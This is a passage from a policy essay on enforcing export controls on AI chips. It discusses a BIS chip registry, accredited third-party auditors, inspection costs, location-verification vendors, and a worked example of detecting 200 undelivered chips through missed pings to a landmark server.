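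A registry of a million chips would need much better record-keeping. BIS could hire a contractor to run the database while remaining legally responsible for it. Whoever ran it, a list of every exported chip and its owner would attract hackers, and companies would want assurances that competitors could not see it.

### Accredited auditors

BIS also has few people to carry out the inspections in CSET's plan. One export control officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and the agency makes roughly 1,500 end-use checks a year worldwide, across all controlled goods. These figures come from Erich Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, which summarises a proposal by Onni Aarne and Grunewald for private auditors to do much of this work.

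The importer would hire the auditor and presumably pay for the audit. BIS would accredit audit firms, approve their plans and penalise any firm that failed to carry out its plan. It could make an audit a condition of an export licence, or waive the licence requirement for importers that used an approved auditor. The waiver would give importers a reason to cooperate with the auditor. Hiring a firm also means agreeing to let it in, so a refusal like Megaspeed's would quickly put the waiver at risk.

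The auditor would make random visits, count the servers, inspect a few of them closely and report any evidence of a violation to BIS. Grunewald suggests that the big accounting firms or testing companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas could do the job. The list of candidates also includes manufacturers, but BIS should not let a chip designer audit its own customers, because the designer would have the same conflict of interest as one running the landmark servers.

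An independent firm would also have a conflict of interest if the importer could replace it. Importers might look for the least thorough auditor on BIS's list, and the penalty for not following an audit plan would do little about an auditor who made every visit but inspected carelessly.

Australia already accepts a version of this arrangement for food exports. According to its Department of Agriculture's *Approved auditor information*, the business under audit generally pays the auditor. The department does not treat this as a conflict of interest, but the auditor cannot be a direct employee of the business. Far more money is at stake in a single chip audit, so BIS would need stronger safeguards. It could assign an auditor to each site and bill the importer, and its own officers could repeat some visits without warning.

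#### What inspections would cost

Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if larger sites get more visits. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or $2.50 per chip. That is roughly $3,000 per inspection, which is low if the auditor has to fly in but plausible for a firm with staff in Kuala Lumpur. BIS would need 6 to 14 full-time staff to run the programme.

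At that price, inspecting a million chips would cost no more than Avellar and Grunewald's lowest estimate for the landmark network. This seems hard to reconcile with CSET's simulations. Scale may be part of the explanation, since inspecting 10 million chips would cost $25 million a year at the same rate, while the landmark network might hardly need to grow. Pings can also check every chip each week, whereas months may pass between inspections. CSET may also have assumed more expensive inspections.

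#### Who could do each check

Auditors could do more than visit data centres. Avellar and Grunewald specify who could carry out each kind of check:

| Check | Who could carry it out |
|---|---|
| Comparing export papers | The exporter's compliance staff, an accredited auditor or BIS |
| Inspecting the site | BIS or an accredited auditor |
| Inspecting by live video | BIS or an accredited auditor, with the data centre's staff carrying the camera in a walkthrough |
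| Recalling random chips | BIS or an accredited auditor picks the chips, and the end user sends them |
| Timing replies | The designer provides the firmware and landmark servers, and the exporter or end user starts the checks |
| Screening customers | The seller's compliance staff, an accredited auditor or an accredited screening service |
| Measuring the computing power sold to each customer | The cloud provider, which reports to BIS or an accredited auditor |

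This division mostly fits CSET's plan. The main difference is that CSET would take the landmark servers away from the designer. BIS has not yet created an accreditation system, so there are no accredited auditors to do this work.

### Companies that want the work

Some companies already offer to track chips, including GeoComply, which is best known for checking that online gamblers are in places where they may legally bet. Its *Location verification for export controls* invites exporters' compliance teams to book a demonstration, and a February 2026 paper on the company's website urges Congress to pass the Chip Security Act. GeoComply could profit from the act, so its assurances that the technology is ready deserve some scepticism.

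A certified third party might be a good operator because it does not sell chips and would not lose a sale by reporting a diversion. This advantage would shrink if exporters or data centres could choose the operator and cancel its contract. BIS should therefore appoint the operator and require outside tests of the operator's servers. An operator might also exaggerate the number of suspicious chips to make its service look necessary, so BIS should track how many of the operator's alerts prove correct.

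Other commercial methods do not need landmark servers. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes one in which neighbouring systems constantly check that the others are still there. This shows that the systems are together but not where they are, so if all the servers moved to Shenzhen together, they could still confirm one another's presence. The method could reveal that someone had removed 25 servers from a working data centre, but not that 25 others had never arrived.

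### The thousand chips with a certified operator

Suppose BIS keeps the registry, a certified company runs a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur, and the cloud provider has an accredited auditor. The reseller records in the registry that it sold the provider 125 servers containing 1,000 chips. The chips have 90 days to start replying to the landmark server from near the provider's site, but only 800 do. On day 91 the landmark operator, which has no sales to the provider to protect, sends BIS the serial numbers of the other 200.

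BIS can then see who was responsible for the missing servers. If the provider accepted only 100 servers in the registry, the reseller still has to account for the other 25. If the provider accepted all 125, it has to produce them. If the two are working together, the provider has formally accepted 25 servers that it cannot show.

If the provider says the servers are still in crates, the auditor can go to the warehouse with the serial numbers, open all the crates and ask for a signed reply from every chip. This might take a day or two. If the servers are genuine, BIS can extend the deadline. If the provider refuses to open the crates, the auditor reports the refusal and BIS can stop further deliveries.

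Without pings, the auditor would not know which servers to suspect. If the provider had filled the gaps with 25 dummies, the auditor would see 125 servers and have to test a sample. Switching on 13 servers chosen at random would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy.

But an auditor might not visit a small site for a long time. If Grunewald's 70 inspections a month were spread in proportion to the number of chips at each site, a site with 1,000 would get a visit about every 14 months and have only about a one-in-three chance of a visit in any six months. The 95% figure for the whole fleet would depend on most chips being in much larger data centres. Smugglers would therefore prefer small sites, and BIS could counter this by requiring an inspection soon after every large delivery.

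By day 91, the missing chips may have been running in Shenzhen for two months. BIS could refuse the provider's next order and give prosecutors the registry entries and the auditor's report.
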